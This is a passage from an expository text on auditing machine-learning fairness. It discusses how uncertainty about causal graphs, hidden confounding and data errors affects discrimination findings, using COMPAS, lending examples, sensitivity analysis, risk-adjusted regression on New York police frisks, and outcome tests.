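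Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. They required race, age and sex to come before the criminal-record variables and forbade arrows among those three, which left 352 graphs. When they changed white defendants' race to African American in the causal models, the gradient-boosted classifier switched 28.8 percent of its predictions from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend". The reported interval was 28.8 to 28.8 percent. For two other types of classifier, the shares were 26.5 and 42.2 percent, also with narrow intervals.

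The answer is still uncertain when the interval has no width, because every model was applied to the same 1,230 test defendants and the interval doesn't account for chance in which defendants were included. If 300 of them were white people with a favourable prediction, sampling error would add about 5 points in each direction. The graphs agree so closely here partly because the constraints ruled out the arrows among race, sex and age that had made the estimates differ so much in the 2023 study of the same county. If nothing affects race, the total effect of race equals the raw disparity, whatever the arrows among the downstream variables.

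The 28.8 percent figure also includes every path from race to the prediction, so someone who regards prior offences as an allowed variable could accept all 352 graphs and still reject the figure as a measure of discrimination.

Without constraints, the results on the Adult census data suggested no discrimination, but the intervals were wide. When the researchers required age, native country, race and sex to come first in the causal order, they found strong evidence that the classifiers disadvantaged women. This finding varied less across the constrained graphs, even though their arrows differed more and the uncertainty score for the whole graph rose from 0.50 to 0.67. An auditor should therefore pay more attention to how much the finding varies across the possible graphs than to the number of disputed arrows, many of which may not affect it.

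### Building a fair model without knowing the graph

A firm may want a model that is fair whichever graph turns out to be right. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, train a model to be approximately counterfactually fair under several causal models at once, which they call worlds. An invented lender shows why they settle for "approximately". The lender scores applicants by income, in thousands of dollars, and can deduct $c$ from men's incomes before applying a weight $w$. With $M=1$ for men and 0 for women,

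$$\text{score}=w\,(\text{income}-cM)$$

In world 1, being a man adds 10 to a person's income. In world 2, sex has no effect on income. If a man had been a woman, his score would have changed by

$$w(10-c)\ \text{in world 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad wc\ \text{in world 2}$$

Deducting 10 makes the score fair in world 1, and deducting nothing makes it fair in world 2, but no single deduction makes it fair in both. The best compromise is $c=5$, which leaves a gap of $5w$ in each world, where $w$ is the weight on income. To keep the gap within a limit $\varepsilon$, the lender needs $w\le\varepsilon/5$. It can use the full weight of 1 if it tolerates a gap of 5, but only 0.2 if it tolerates a gap of 1. To be perfectly fair in both worlds, it has to ignore income. With enough different worlds, the only perfectly fair model gives everyone the same score.

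Russell and colleagues therefore let the user choose $\varepsilon$, and they add a penalty during training whenever the gap in any world exceeds it. They rejected averaging over the worlds according to their probabilities. If the lender thinks world 1 is 90 percent likely and weights the two fair scores by probability, it deducts 9, and the gap in world 2 is $9w$. A regulator may want a limit on the worst case, which such an average doesn't provide.

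They tested the method on two data sets, the grades of more than 20,000 law students and COMPAS, with two worlds for each. Accuracy fell as they reduced the permitted gap, but on COMPAS their models still did clearly better than a constant prediction at the stricter settings. They required the gap to stay within the limit for 95 percent of people in both worlds, so it could exceed the limit for some individuals.

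The user has to specify every world in full, including the equations and the distributions of the unmeasured variables. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the work, called this "an overly strong requirement" and asked where the list of candidate models would come from. Causal discovery can suggest graphs but doesn't supply all the equations. The method offers no protection if the true world isn't on the list.

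#### Using only variables that the attribute can't affect

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) build fair models from only an equivalence class of causal graphs and any arrows the user already knows. They sort variables by whether they are downstream of the protected attribute in all of the remaining graphs, some of them, or none. A model that uses only variables from the last group is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is right. If the user also assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute, the middle group is empty, and the model can use the same variables as if the true graph were known.

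That assumption rules out the graph in which household income affects the applicant's recorded sex. It would therefore settle the dispute over the loan table in advance, even though it sounds harmless for sex.

In their simulations with ten variables, the average prediction error rose from 0.621 for a model that used every variable to 1.137 for one that used only the safe variables. Even a model built from the true graph had an error of 1.065, so most of the increase came from requiring fairness and only a small part from not knowing the graph. Adding the uncertain variables reduced the error to 1.031 and left a little unfairness, 0.023 compared with 0.288 for the model that used every variable. In these tests, the researchers gave their method the correct equivalence class, which an auditor with real data wouldn't have.

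In real data on 395 mathematics students, the algorithm identified study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and weekends as effects of sex. Removing these variables and sex itself raised the error in predicted grades only from 3.49 to 3.509, presumably because they added little information beyond the other variables. A lender that could not use applicants' income would probably lose much more accuracy.

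Later methods keep the affected variables and penalise their influence. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the average effect of the attribute on the prediction, with exceptions for allowed variables. This works when the remaining graphs all imply the same formula for that effect. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) handles cases where the formulas differ. It lists the possible direct causes of the protected attribute, calculates the effect under each possibility and trains the model to reduce the largest one. This is much quicker than listing whole graphs, because arrows far from the attribute don't matter.

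#### Grouping variables into clusters

Discovery becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, because the algorithm runs more independence tests and each one can give a wrong result. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by looking for arrows between clusters of variables, such as medical results or educational background. The analyst chooses the clusters, and the algorithm infers the arrows between them. The Standard Fairness Model also groups variables, but the analyst decides which group affects which.

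The user has to choose clusters that don't form a loop. Suppose a lender puts income and savings in one cluster, and job grade and job tenure in another. Job grade affects income, and people with savings may find it easier to leave a job, which affects tenure. Each cluster then affects the other, even though the individual variables form no loop.

Chikahara's method lists the sets of clusters that an analyst might need to control for and trains the model to reduce the largest unfairness across them. If the assumptions hold and the cluster graph is correct, at least one of the listed sets is a correct one to control for. The training only penalises unfairness, so some unfairness can remain.

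He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On Adult, AUC fell from 0.874 for an unconstrained model to 0.829 for the cluster method, and the unfairness score fell from 0.030 to 0.014. On a German credit data set, AUC fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, while unfairness fell from 0.173 to 0.065. The two 2024 methods scored 0.015 for unfairness on Adult, so the cluster method's advantage there was in accuracy.

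No one knows the true graphs for these real data sets, so Chikahara calculated the unfairness scores using graphs from earlier research. If those graphs are wrong, the scores may be wrong too. His method and the 2022 and 2024 methods also assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones.

### Who chooses the candidate graphs?

Whoever chooses the candidate graphs can often choose the finding. The lender in the loan table could list only graphs in which income affects recorded sex, and report that it favours women by 4 points. It could also add far-fetched graphs until the range included zero, then call the evidence inconclusive. A range can easily reach zero this way. In the simulation's unconstrained run, it did so because the list included graphs in which $A$ affected nothing that the classifier used.

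Supporters of these methods can reply that the auditor has to state what she excludes. An opponent can use wage data to challenge the claim that sex doesn't affect income. The same claim may be implicit in a regression with fifteen controls, where it's harder to challenge. An opponent with access to the data can also drop an exclusion and rerun the analysis. In the simulation, dropping the false constraint would widen the interval from 0–0.048 to 0–0.678. That wouldn't prove discrimination, but it would show that the reassuring result depended entirely on leaving out one arrow. An auditor could publish such a rerun for each of her exclusions.

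*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* proposes that a firm publish its graph, with a version number, before using a model. The firm then can't choose a graph to suit its defence after a complaint arrives, although it can still publish a self-serving graph at the start. Independent experts may help, but they disagree too. In that project, two experts chose the arrows into the outcome and labelled which were acceptable. Their agreement scores were 0.81 for the arrows and 0.74 for the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

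*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) treats combining experts' graphs as a problem of combining their judgements. A majority vote on each arrow can fail. Suppose one expert thinks health affects savings and savings affect tenure, a second thinks savings affect tenure and tenure affects health, and a third thinks tenure affects health and health affects savings. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, but together the arrows form a loop, which no causal graph can contain.

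An opponent could search for a graph that overturns the finding instead of agreeing on a list of graphs. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes using such a search to test advice to software developers, such as whether to train on all available features. The search starts from a graph that fits the data and makes small changes until a fairness result shifts by more than a set amount or time runs out. If it finds such a graph, the two sides can argue about a specific arrow. If it finds none, it may have stopped too soon.

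The reply is weakest for assumptions that nobody thinks to list, such as the choice of variables or the form of the equations. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) show how much these can matter in the related problem of advising people what to change after a refusal. In a simulation with 20 variables, they looked for advice that would work under every candidate graph. They found some for 341 of 1,000 people, and it actually worked for 251 of them. When they required success under only some of the graphs, they found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, even though all 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models.

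Requiring agreement across all the graphs made the advice more reliable, but about a quarter of it still failed. The researchers recommend reporting the graphs under which the advice fails as well as the share under which it succeeds. They also warn that this share isn't the probability that the advice is right. Likewise, if 95 of 100 candidate graphs in an audit show discrimination, the chance of discrimination isn't necessarily 95 percent, because the true graph may be among the other five or missing from the list.

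## How much hidden error would overturn a finding?

An auditor can't include a variable in her candidate graphs if nobody has thought of it, but she can calculate how strong such a variable would have to be to change her conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The finding is safer if only a very strong hidden cause could overturn it.

Suppose a lender approves women 8 percentage points less often than men with the same measured characteristics. By the earlier formula for omitted-variable bias, if a clean payment history were 20 points more common among men, it would have to raise approval by 40 points to explain the gap ($0.2\times0.4=0.08$). If it were only 10 points more common, it would have to raise approval by 80 points, which is hard to believe.

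### The robustness value

This calculation is harder for savings, which have no natural yes-or-no version, or for several hidden causes acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, therefore measure strength by the share of variation that a hidden variable explains. Let $X$ be the measured controls in a linear regression of the decision $D$ on the attribute $A$. Then $R^2_{A\sim U\mid X}$ is the share of the variation in $A$ left over after controlling for $X$ that the hidden variable $U$ explains, and $R^2_{D\sim U\mid A,X}$ is the same for $D$ after controlling for $A$ and $X$. Leaving $U$ out shifts the estimated gap by

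$$|\text{bias}|=\text{se}\times\sqrt{df\times\frac{R^2_{D\sim U\mid A,X}\;R^2_{A\sim U\mid X}}{1-R^2_{A\sim U\mid X}}}$$

Here $se$ is the standard error of the gap, and $df$ is the degrees of freedom (the number of applicants minus the number of regression coefficients). For a group of hidden variables, the formula gives the largest possible bias.

The robustness value, RV, is the share that $U$ would have to explain of both $A$ and $D$ to reduce the gap to zero. An auditor can calculate it from the gap's t-value, which is the gap divided by its standard error:

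$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

If the 8-point gap has a standard error of 2 points and the regression has 1,600 degrees of freedom, then $t=4$ and

$$f=\frac{4}{\sqrt{1600}}=0.1,\qquad RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{0.0001+0.04}-0.01\right)\approx0.095$$

A hidden variable could therefore account for the whole gap if it explained 9.5 percent of the leftover variation in both sex and approval, but not if it explained less than that of each. For example, suppose half the applicants are women and the hidden variable is unrelated to the measured controls. A variable that meets the 9.5 percent threshold might then be a qualification that 65 percent of men and 34 percent of women have, and that raises the chance of approval by about 26 percentage points.

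If the hidden variable explains more than 9.5 percent of the leftover variation in either approval or sex but less than 9.5 percent in the other, the auditor needs the full formula. A variable that explained 20 percent of the leftover variation in approval but only 2 percent of that in sex would remove 5.1 of the 8 points. A variable that explained all the leftover variation in approval would need to explain only 1 percent of that in sex to remove the whole gap.

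A smaller hidden bias is enough to make the gap statistically insignificant. In this example, a variable that explained 5 percent of each would be enough.

A large sample doesn't protect a finding from hidden causes. With 160,000 degrees of freedom and the same t-value of 4, the robustness value falls to 1 percent. The gap is just as statistically significant but much smaller relative to the variation in approval, so a much weaker hidden cause could explain it.

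### Comparing a hidden cause with a measured one

Few people have an opinion about whether an unmeasured variable explains 9.5 percent of the variation in sex, but they may find it easier to judge whether it could matter more than job tenure, which the lender has measured. Cinelli and Hazlett use a measured variable as a benchmark and calculate the most bias a hidden variable could cause if it were as strong as the benchmark, or two or three times as strong.

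Cinelli and Hazlett's own example concerns villagers in Darfur, Sudan. Those injured in raids on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace than their neighbours, and the robustness value was 13.9 percent. Within a village, the attackers harmed people almost indiscriminately, except that they singled out women for sexual violence. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore argued that no hidden cause of injury was likely to be as strong as sex. A hidden cause as strong as sex would leave 77 percent of the estimated effect, while one three times as strong would leave 32 percent, which would no longer be statistically significant.

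In the lending example, suppose that job tenure explains 3 percent of the variation in sex and 6 percent of the variation in approval after controlling for everything else the auditor has measured. The same method gives these results:

| Strength of the hidden cause relative to job tenure | Gap left in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.3 points against women |
| Twice as strong | 0.4 points against women |
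| Three times as strong | 3.6 points in women's favour |

An auditor who put tenure's 3 and 6 percent straight into the bias formula would slightly understate the possible bias, and in other cases this shortcut can be off by much more. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment that had no effect, with one measured and one hidden cause of equal strength. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. Under the shortcut, adjusting for a hidden cause as strong as the measured one still left an effect of 0.31, while their corrected method gave zero. The shortcut fails partly because the treatment is a collider between the two causes, so controlling for it distorts how strong the measured one appears. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett provide software for this kind of analysis in *sensemakr*.

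Hidden causes are also usually related to the measured ones. For example, people with long tenure tend to have more savings. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that some earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls are correlated with the missing variable. Cinelli and Hazlett avoid part of this problem by considering only the part of savings that tenure and the other controls don't predict. A lender who claims that savings matter more than tenure must therefore be making the claim about that part alone.

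Comparing a hidden cause with the measured variables can make a finding look robust when those variables predict the outcome poorly. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares estimates from non-experimental data with the results of an experiment on a new software feature. The estimates matched the experiment for general device performance but not for the specific kind of performance the feature targeted. The researchers suspected that a hidden cause affected only the second outcome. None of their measured variables predicted that outcome well, so a hidden cause could have been many times stronger than all of them without being unusually strong.

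### Hidden influences on a counterfactually fair model

A firm that builds a counterfactually fair model also relies on having found every common cause. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) calculate how unfair such a model could be if the firm missed some. Their first example is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. They assume that race affects students' earlier grades and admission-test scores, and that earlier grades also affect the scores. The model uses only the part of each student's earlier grades and test score that these relationships don't explain.

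The original graph treats the unexplained parts as unrelated. But private tutoring, for example, could raise both a student's grades and her test score. Kilbertus and colleagues test what would happen in four steps:

1. Fit the equations as if the unexplained parts were unrelated, and train the model on those parts.
2. Choose a correlation between the unexplained parts, such as 0.3, and fit the equations again.
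3. Use the new equations to work out what each student's grades and score would have been if she had belonged to another racial group.
4. Put the altered records through the original model and average the squared changes in its predictions.

If the original graph is right, the predictions don't change. The researchers repeat the calculation with stronger correlations to see how quickly unfairness grows. An expert can then judge whether a correlation strong enough to cause serious unfairness is plausible.

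In the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that small errors in the form of the equations caused the first rapid rise and numerical problems caused the second. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones.

There is a reason why correlations of this kind may do little harm. Take a linear version with grades $G$ and test score $T$, in which $p$ is the correlation between the unexplained parts and each part has a variance of 1:

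$$G=A+\varepsilon_G,\qquad T=\alpha A+\beta G+\varepsilon_T$$

An analyst who ignores the correlation will estimate the effect of grades on the score as $\beta+p$ instead of $\beta$, and the direct effect of race as $\alpha-p$ instead of $\alpha$. The two errors cancel in the total effect of race, which remains $\alpha+\beta$, so the model remains fair however large $p$ is. The researchers used curved relationships, for which the errors may not cancel exactly. A hidden cause that affected both recorded race and grades would make the analysis less reassuring, and their method doesn't test for one.

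Their second example used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. They predicted employees' health from race and from satisfaction with their job, managers and organisation. With three unexplained parts, trying every combination of correlations becomes slow, so they used an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst one. Setting every correlation to its maximum doesn't always work, because some combinations are impossible. For instance, if one part is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed about 0.71.

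The survey showed a similar pattern, a quick rise and then a plateau. In both examples, the supposedly fair model scored better at every correlation tested than models trained without a fairness requirement, including one that left out race. However, the researchers scored those other models by how far their predictions differed from the fair model's, not by how much their predictions changed when someone's race changed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the fair model would treat a person more consistently if her race were different.

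### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, start with the Standard Fairness Model. They allow hidden causes to link the attribute to the confounders, the mediators or the outcome, then calculate the smallest and largest direct, indirect and spurious effects that remain possible.

The analyst must choose a number $\Gamma$ that limits how strong the hidden causes can be. If $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding. Suppose that $\Gamma=2$ and that otherwise similar applicants are split evenly between two groups. A hidden characteristic can then be at most a third more or less common within a group than among all similar applicants. If a lender approves 60 percent of one group, that group's approval rate after correcting for the hidden characteristic could be from 45 to 70 percent.

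An analyst who doesn't know how large $\Gamma$ should be can raise it until the range for an effect includes zero. Hidden confounding of that strength could account for the entire estimated effect. At lower values of $\Gamma$, she can still tell which group the effect disadvantages, provided the rest of the graph is right.

Schröder and colleagues also train models to keep the worst case close to zero. They compared three models on simulated data in which a hidden variable affected both the attribute and the outcome. The table gives the range of each effect, averaged over five runs.

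| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | -0.25 to -0.14 | -0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | -0.04 to -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | -0.02 to -0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came from adding any fairness requirement at all. Preparing for hidden confounding reduced the direct effect further. For the second model, however, the upper end of that effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, about as large as the improvement. In other tests, the calculated ranges contained the true effects when $\Gamma$ was large enough. The researchers could check this only because they had created the data.

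They also used a US survey of inmates to predict drug offenders' prison sentences, with race as the attribute and criminal history as the mediator. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the model trained for the worst case predicted similar sentences for both. The training therefore had the intended effect on predictions, but this doesn't show that the chosen $\Gamma$ was large enough to cover the real hidden causes, such as family background or housing.

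Later researchers have tried to make this choice easier or avoid it. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) replaces $\Gamma$ with a number between -1 and 1 that measures how much of the association between a cause and an outcome comes from hidden confounding. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) sets no limit on the strength of hidden confounding. Its algorithm compares every possible distribution of the hidden variables with the COMPAS data and reports the range of unfairness consistent with that data. The analyst still has to choose a definition of fairness, and the paper uses race to illustrate how different definitions can lead to different conclusions.

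### When the records themselves are wrong

Many audits don't estimate causal effects at all. They compare simpler rates, known as parity measures, such as the share of each group that a model approves or how often it misses people who will default. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied how three kinds of data error affect these comparisons:

- The recorded outcome may differ from the one the firm cares about. A company may want to predict how good employees are, for example, but have only their performance reviews, which may be biased.
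- Some people may be missing. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it gave them a loan.
- The firm's other policies may change the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest may cause some of that group's defaults, then use those defaults to justify refusing more of its members.

Fawkes and colleagues drew a causal graph for each error, set a limit on the error's size, and used an algorithm to find the largest gap between groups that was consistent with the data. They did this for 14 data sets that fairness researchers often use. On each one, they trained a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree to satisfy each of six parity measures, which made 18 classifiers per data set.

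Small errors in the data were often enough to make a good result meaningless. One classifier was trained on the Adult census data to satisfy equalized odds, which requires both the false alarm rate and the missed case rate to be similar across groups. If up to 5 percent of the recorded outcomes were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population was missing, the gap between groups could be as large as the measure allows.

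A hypothetical lender shows why 5 percent can matter so much. The lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups and has recorded 100 defaults in each group. Its model predicted 80 of those 100, so it appears to miss 20 percent of defaults in both groups. Now suppose that 5 percent of the 2,000 records are wrong, and that all 100 errors are defaults in group 0 that the model missed and the lender recorded as repaid. The model has then missed 120 of 200 defaults in group 0, or 60 percent. The effect is this large because the errors make up half of that group's defaults.

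Comparing approval rates is safer in this respect because it doesn't use repayment records. Fawkes and colleagues found that such comparisons were the most robust overall, and that measures of whether a prediction is equally reliable for each group were generally the most fragile. But approval rates aren't the best choice for every audit, because they can't show whether a difference in repayment justifies a difference in approval.

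These are also worst cases. Real recording errors are unlikely to fall entirely on the people who would make a model look worst. So a wide range means that the auditor needs more information about the errors before she can call a classifier fair, not that the classifier is probably unfair.

Adding an assumption can create false confidence, however. Fawkes and colleagues illustrate this with the COMPAS data, which show only the offences that the authorities recorded. They first assumed that some reoffenders escape detection but that nobody's record contains a false reoffence. This left the share of reoffenders whom the model failed to flag uncertain. They then assumed that, within each racial group, the people who escape detection are a random sample of all reoffenders. This removed the uncertainty about that share, no matter how many reoffenders had escaped detection.

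The second assumption is convenient but probably false. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely and the model uses information related to neighbourhood, the model will tend to flag the same reoffenders the police catch. Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis "can be dangerously misleading if we include unrealistic assumptions". They recommend starting the analysis with as few assumptions as possible and then adding others, so readers can see which ones narrow the range.

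### What if the visible arrows are wrong?

Most of these methods take the arrows between measured variables as given and vary only the assumptions about what is hidden. They don't test whether a reversed arrow or a tainted control would change the finding, so the auditor needs to vary the graph separately.

In the earlier loan table, women's approval rate was 11 points lower than men's overall but 4 points higher within each income band. Suppose an auditor has records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women but not their incomes. The 11-point gap has a robustness value of 10.7 percent. Income would explain 9 percent of the variation in sex and 24 percent of the remaining variation in approval, which is enough to turn an 11-point gap against women into a 4-point gap in their favour.

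The bias formula is correct whichever way the arrow between sex and income runs, because it gives only the change in the regression. It can't show whether that change corrects an error or, if sex affects income, removes part of the total effect.

A tainted control can make a wrong finding look completely secure. In the earlier promotion example, controlling for the managers' biased ratings made a fair committee appear to favour women by exactly one point. Sex and the rating predict the score perfectly, so the robustness value is 100 percent. Only a hidden variable that explained all the leftover variation in sex could overturn the finding.

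Skill is such a variable. Men and women in the example are equally skilled overall, but women needed one more point of skill than men to get the same rating. Controlling for the rating therefore creates a close relationship between skill and sex, because among people with the same rating, skill reveals a person's sex. An expert who considered only how skill differs between men and women in general would probably dismiss skill by mistake.

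*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* gives an example in which a missing arrow matters much more than a hidden cause. The paper retested a finding that a model broke the paper's fairness limit of 0.05, using a graph with a direct arrow from sex to the outcome. The lower end of the interval stayed at 0.172 or above at every strength of hidden confounding tested. In the test described earlier, deleting the direct arrow brought the estimate below the limit.

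### Who decides how strong a hidden cause could be?

A regulator and a lender can accept every number in the table and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about which row applies. In the job tenure example, the regulator could argue that nothing the auditor missed is likely to matter more than tenure, so women are at a disadvantage of at least 4.3 points. The lender could reply that its loan officers also consider payment history, which matters three times as much as tenure, so the gap could disappear or reverse.

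The regulator and the lender can also disagree about which benchmark to use. If the regulator picks a variable that barely affects approval, even a hidden cause three times as strong will leave most of the gap, but if the lender picks income, a hidden cause as strong as income may remove all of it. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore warn about weak benchmarks and say that whoever chooses a benchmark should have evidence that it is among the strongest predictors of the treatment or the outcome.

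They also reject any universal threshold for the robustness value. A value of 15 percent may be reassuring if researchers know how people came to receive a treatment and have measured nearly everything that mattered, but it is not very reassuring if nobody knows what else might have affected the decision. Researchers may come close to knowing and measuring all the causes of approval when a lender's automated system decides, because the code lists its inputs. They know less about what affected the decision when loan officers use their own judgement.

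If a lender objects that hidden causes could explain a regulator's finding, the same objection applies to the lender's own results. Suppose its regression shows a gap of only 1 point against women, with the same standard error and benchmark as before. A hidden cause as strong as tenure could shift that estimate by 3.7 points in either direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from 4.7 points against women to 2.7 points in their favour. If the lender considers such a cause plausible when the regulator finds discrimination, it can't treat its own 1-point gap as proof that it treats women fairly.

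Sensitivity analysis is most useful when someone has to name the hidden cause. The objection that a study may have missed something applies to every study, but the regulator can ask for the records and check a claim that payment history matters three times as much as tenure. If poor payment history is about as common among men as among women, it can't explain the gap, however much it affects approval.

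## Is it enough to control for what predicts the outcome?

In the earlier loan table, whether women lose or gain overall depends on whether sex affects income or income affects the recorded sex. An auditor might avoid this dispute by checking whether income predicts repayment and then comparing men and women who are equally likely to repay.

Suppose 95 percent of high-income borrowers and 85 percent of low-income borrowers repay, regardless of sex. Men and women with the same predicted repayment are then in the same income band, and within each band the lender approves women 4 points more often than men. If instead 90 percent repay in both bands, all applicants have the same predicted repayment, so the auditor compares all men with all women and finds that women are approved 11 points less often. In both cases, the auditor can measure the gap without knowing the direction of the arrow between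 sex and income.

### The diploma at Duke Power

This approach tries to solve a problem that the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. The usual example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for certain promotions, and Black employees were much less likely than white employees to have one. In 1971 the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful, regardless of the company's motives, because a diploma did not indicate better job performance.

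A regression that controlled for diplomas would have found nothing wrong. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show why in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, the latest version of their 2018 paper on omitted and included variables. In their model, $E$ is an employee's experience, from 0 for the newest to 1 for the longest-serving, and is unrelated to race. $H$ is 1 for employees with a diploma and 0 for the rest. The company promotes people with probability

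$$P(D=1\mid E,H)=E\times H$$

Suppose 65 percent of white employees and 35 percent of Black employees have diplomas. Among people with the same experience and the same diploma status, the racial gap in promotions is zero. Among people with the same experience, it is

$$E\times(0.65-0.35)=0.3E$$

which averages 15 percentage points. The zero correctly shows that the company ignored race when it promoted people, but it hides the gap that the Court objected to. The model doesn't require race to affect who gets a diploma. A correlation between the two is enough.

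### How risk-adjusted regression works

Real variables are rarely as irrelevant as the diploma in this model. Jung and colleagues think a diploma probably predicts job performance a little, even among people with the same experience. Leaving it out would then ignore something relevant, while controlling for it would excuse too much. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the usual list of controls with a single one, the predicted outcome. Their main example is the decision to frisk someone the police have stopped:

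1. Take the people whom officers frisked, and train a model to predict who had a weapon from everything recorded before the frisk.
2. Use the model to estimate the chance that each stopped person had a weapon, including those whom officers did not frisk.
3. Regress the decision to frisk on race and this estimated risk, with no other controls.
4. Suppose the risk estimates are wrong by some average amount, and calculate the largest and smallest racial gaps that are then possible.

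The regression in step 3 is

$$D_i=\alpha_{\text{group}(i)}+\gamma\hat R_i+\text{error}$$

where $\hat R_i$ is person $i$'s estimated risk. The difference between two groups' values of $\alpha$ is the gap between people with equal estimated risk. Step 4 limits the average distance between the true risks $R_i$ and the estimates:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|R_i-\hat R_i|\le\epsilon$$

The data rule out some of the errors this limit would allow. For example, if officers found weapons on 3 percent of the white people they frisked, the true risks of those people must average about 3 percent.

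The method can still miss a lender's overreaction to a small difference in repayment. Suppose 91 percent of high-income borrowers repay and 90 percent of low-income ones. Applicants with equal predicted repayment still have equal incomes, so the auditor would again report 4 points in women's favour. She would miss that the lender approves high-income applicants 50 points more often, although they repay only one point more often. Adding variables such as job tenure would help. If low-income applicants with long tenure repay as often as high-income applicants, the regression compares the two groups directly and shows whether the lender approves them equally often.

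### 2.2 million police stops

Jung and colleagues applied the method to New York police stops from 2008 to 2011. The law allows a frisk only to protect the officer's safety, so whether the officer finds a weapon is a reasonable measure of success. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black ones and 58 percent of the Hispanic ones. An earlier version of the paper compared three ways of measuring that difference:

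| Comparison | Odds that officers frisked a Black or Hispanic pedestrian, relative to a white one |
|---|---|
| All stopped pedestrians | About 1.7 times |
| Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Equal estimated chance of having a weapon | About 2 times |

The ordinary regression gives a low figure because it controls for factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races than others but barely predicted whether someone had a weapon. The risk-adjusted figure is even higher than the raw one because the model estimated that 2.7 percent of the white pedestrians had weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black pedestrians and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic ones.

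The researchers also simulated officers who ignored race but relied on the same recorded factors as the real ones. The ordinary regression showed almost no racial gap, while the risk-adjusted one showed that the odds of being frisked still differed by race, by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7, among people of equal risk. Both results are right, because the ordinary regression estimates whether officers responded to race itself, while the risk-adjusted one measures a disparity that the purpose of the frisk doesn't justify. Jung and colleagues stress that they are not estimating a causal effect of race.

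The finding for New York is fairly robust to errors in the risk estimates. In the earlier version, it held even when the analysis allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. But the study covers only people whom the police stopped, and biased stops can hide discrimination, as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo again warn in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020).

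### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed an older approach, the outcome test, which looks at the results of decisions. If Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the lender may be approving only exceptionally reliable Black applicants. The test is attractive because the auditor needs no controls.

The outcome test can find discrimination where there is none. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, whatever their group. In the blue group 71 percent of borrowers repay, and in the red group 64 percent do, so the test suggests that the bank holds the blue group to a higher standard. But the blue group's average is higher because more of its borrowers are far above the threshold. The bank's standard determines who only just qualifies,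 while the average includes everyone above the threshold. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel found in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) that this problem can mislead analysts in practice. They propose a different method, which estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together. Gaebler and Goel say that such estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

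Gaebler and Goel's solution combines the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. They report discrimination against a group only if the bank approves that group less often and its approved members repay more often. In the example, the bank approves blue applicants more often, so the combined test correctly detects no discrimination.

The combined test is reliable if the proportion of applicants who are blue either always rises or always falls as the chance of repayment rises. It can fail if one group's chances of repayment are more spread out than the other's. In a second example, the bank again uses a 50 percent threshold for everyone. It approves 38 percent of blue applicants and 50 percent of red ones, and 67 percent of blue borrowers repay compared with 62 percent of red ones, so the combined test wrongly reports discrimination.

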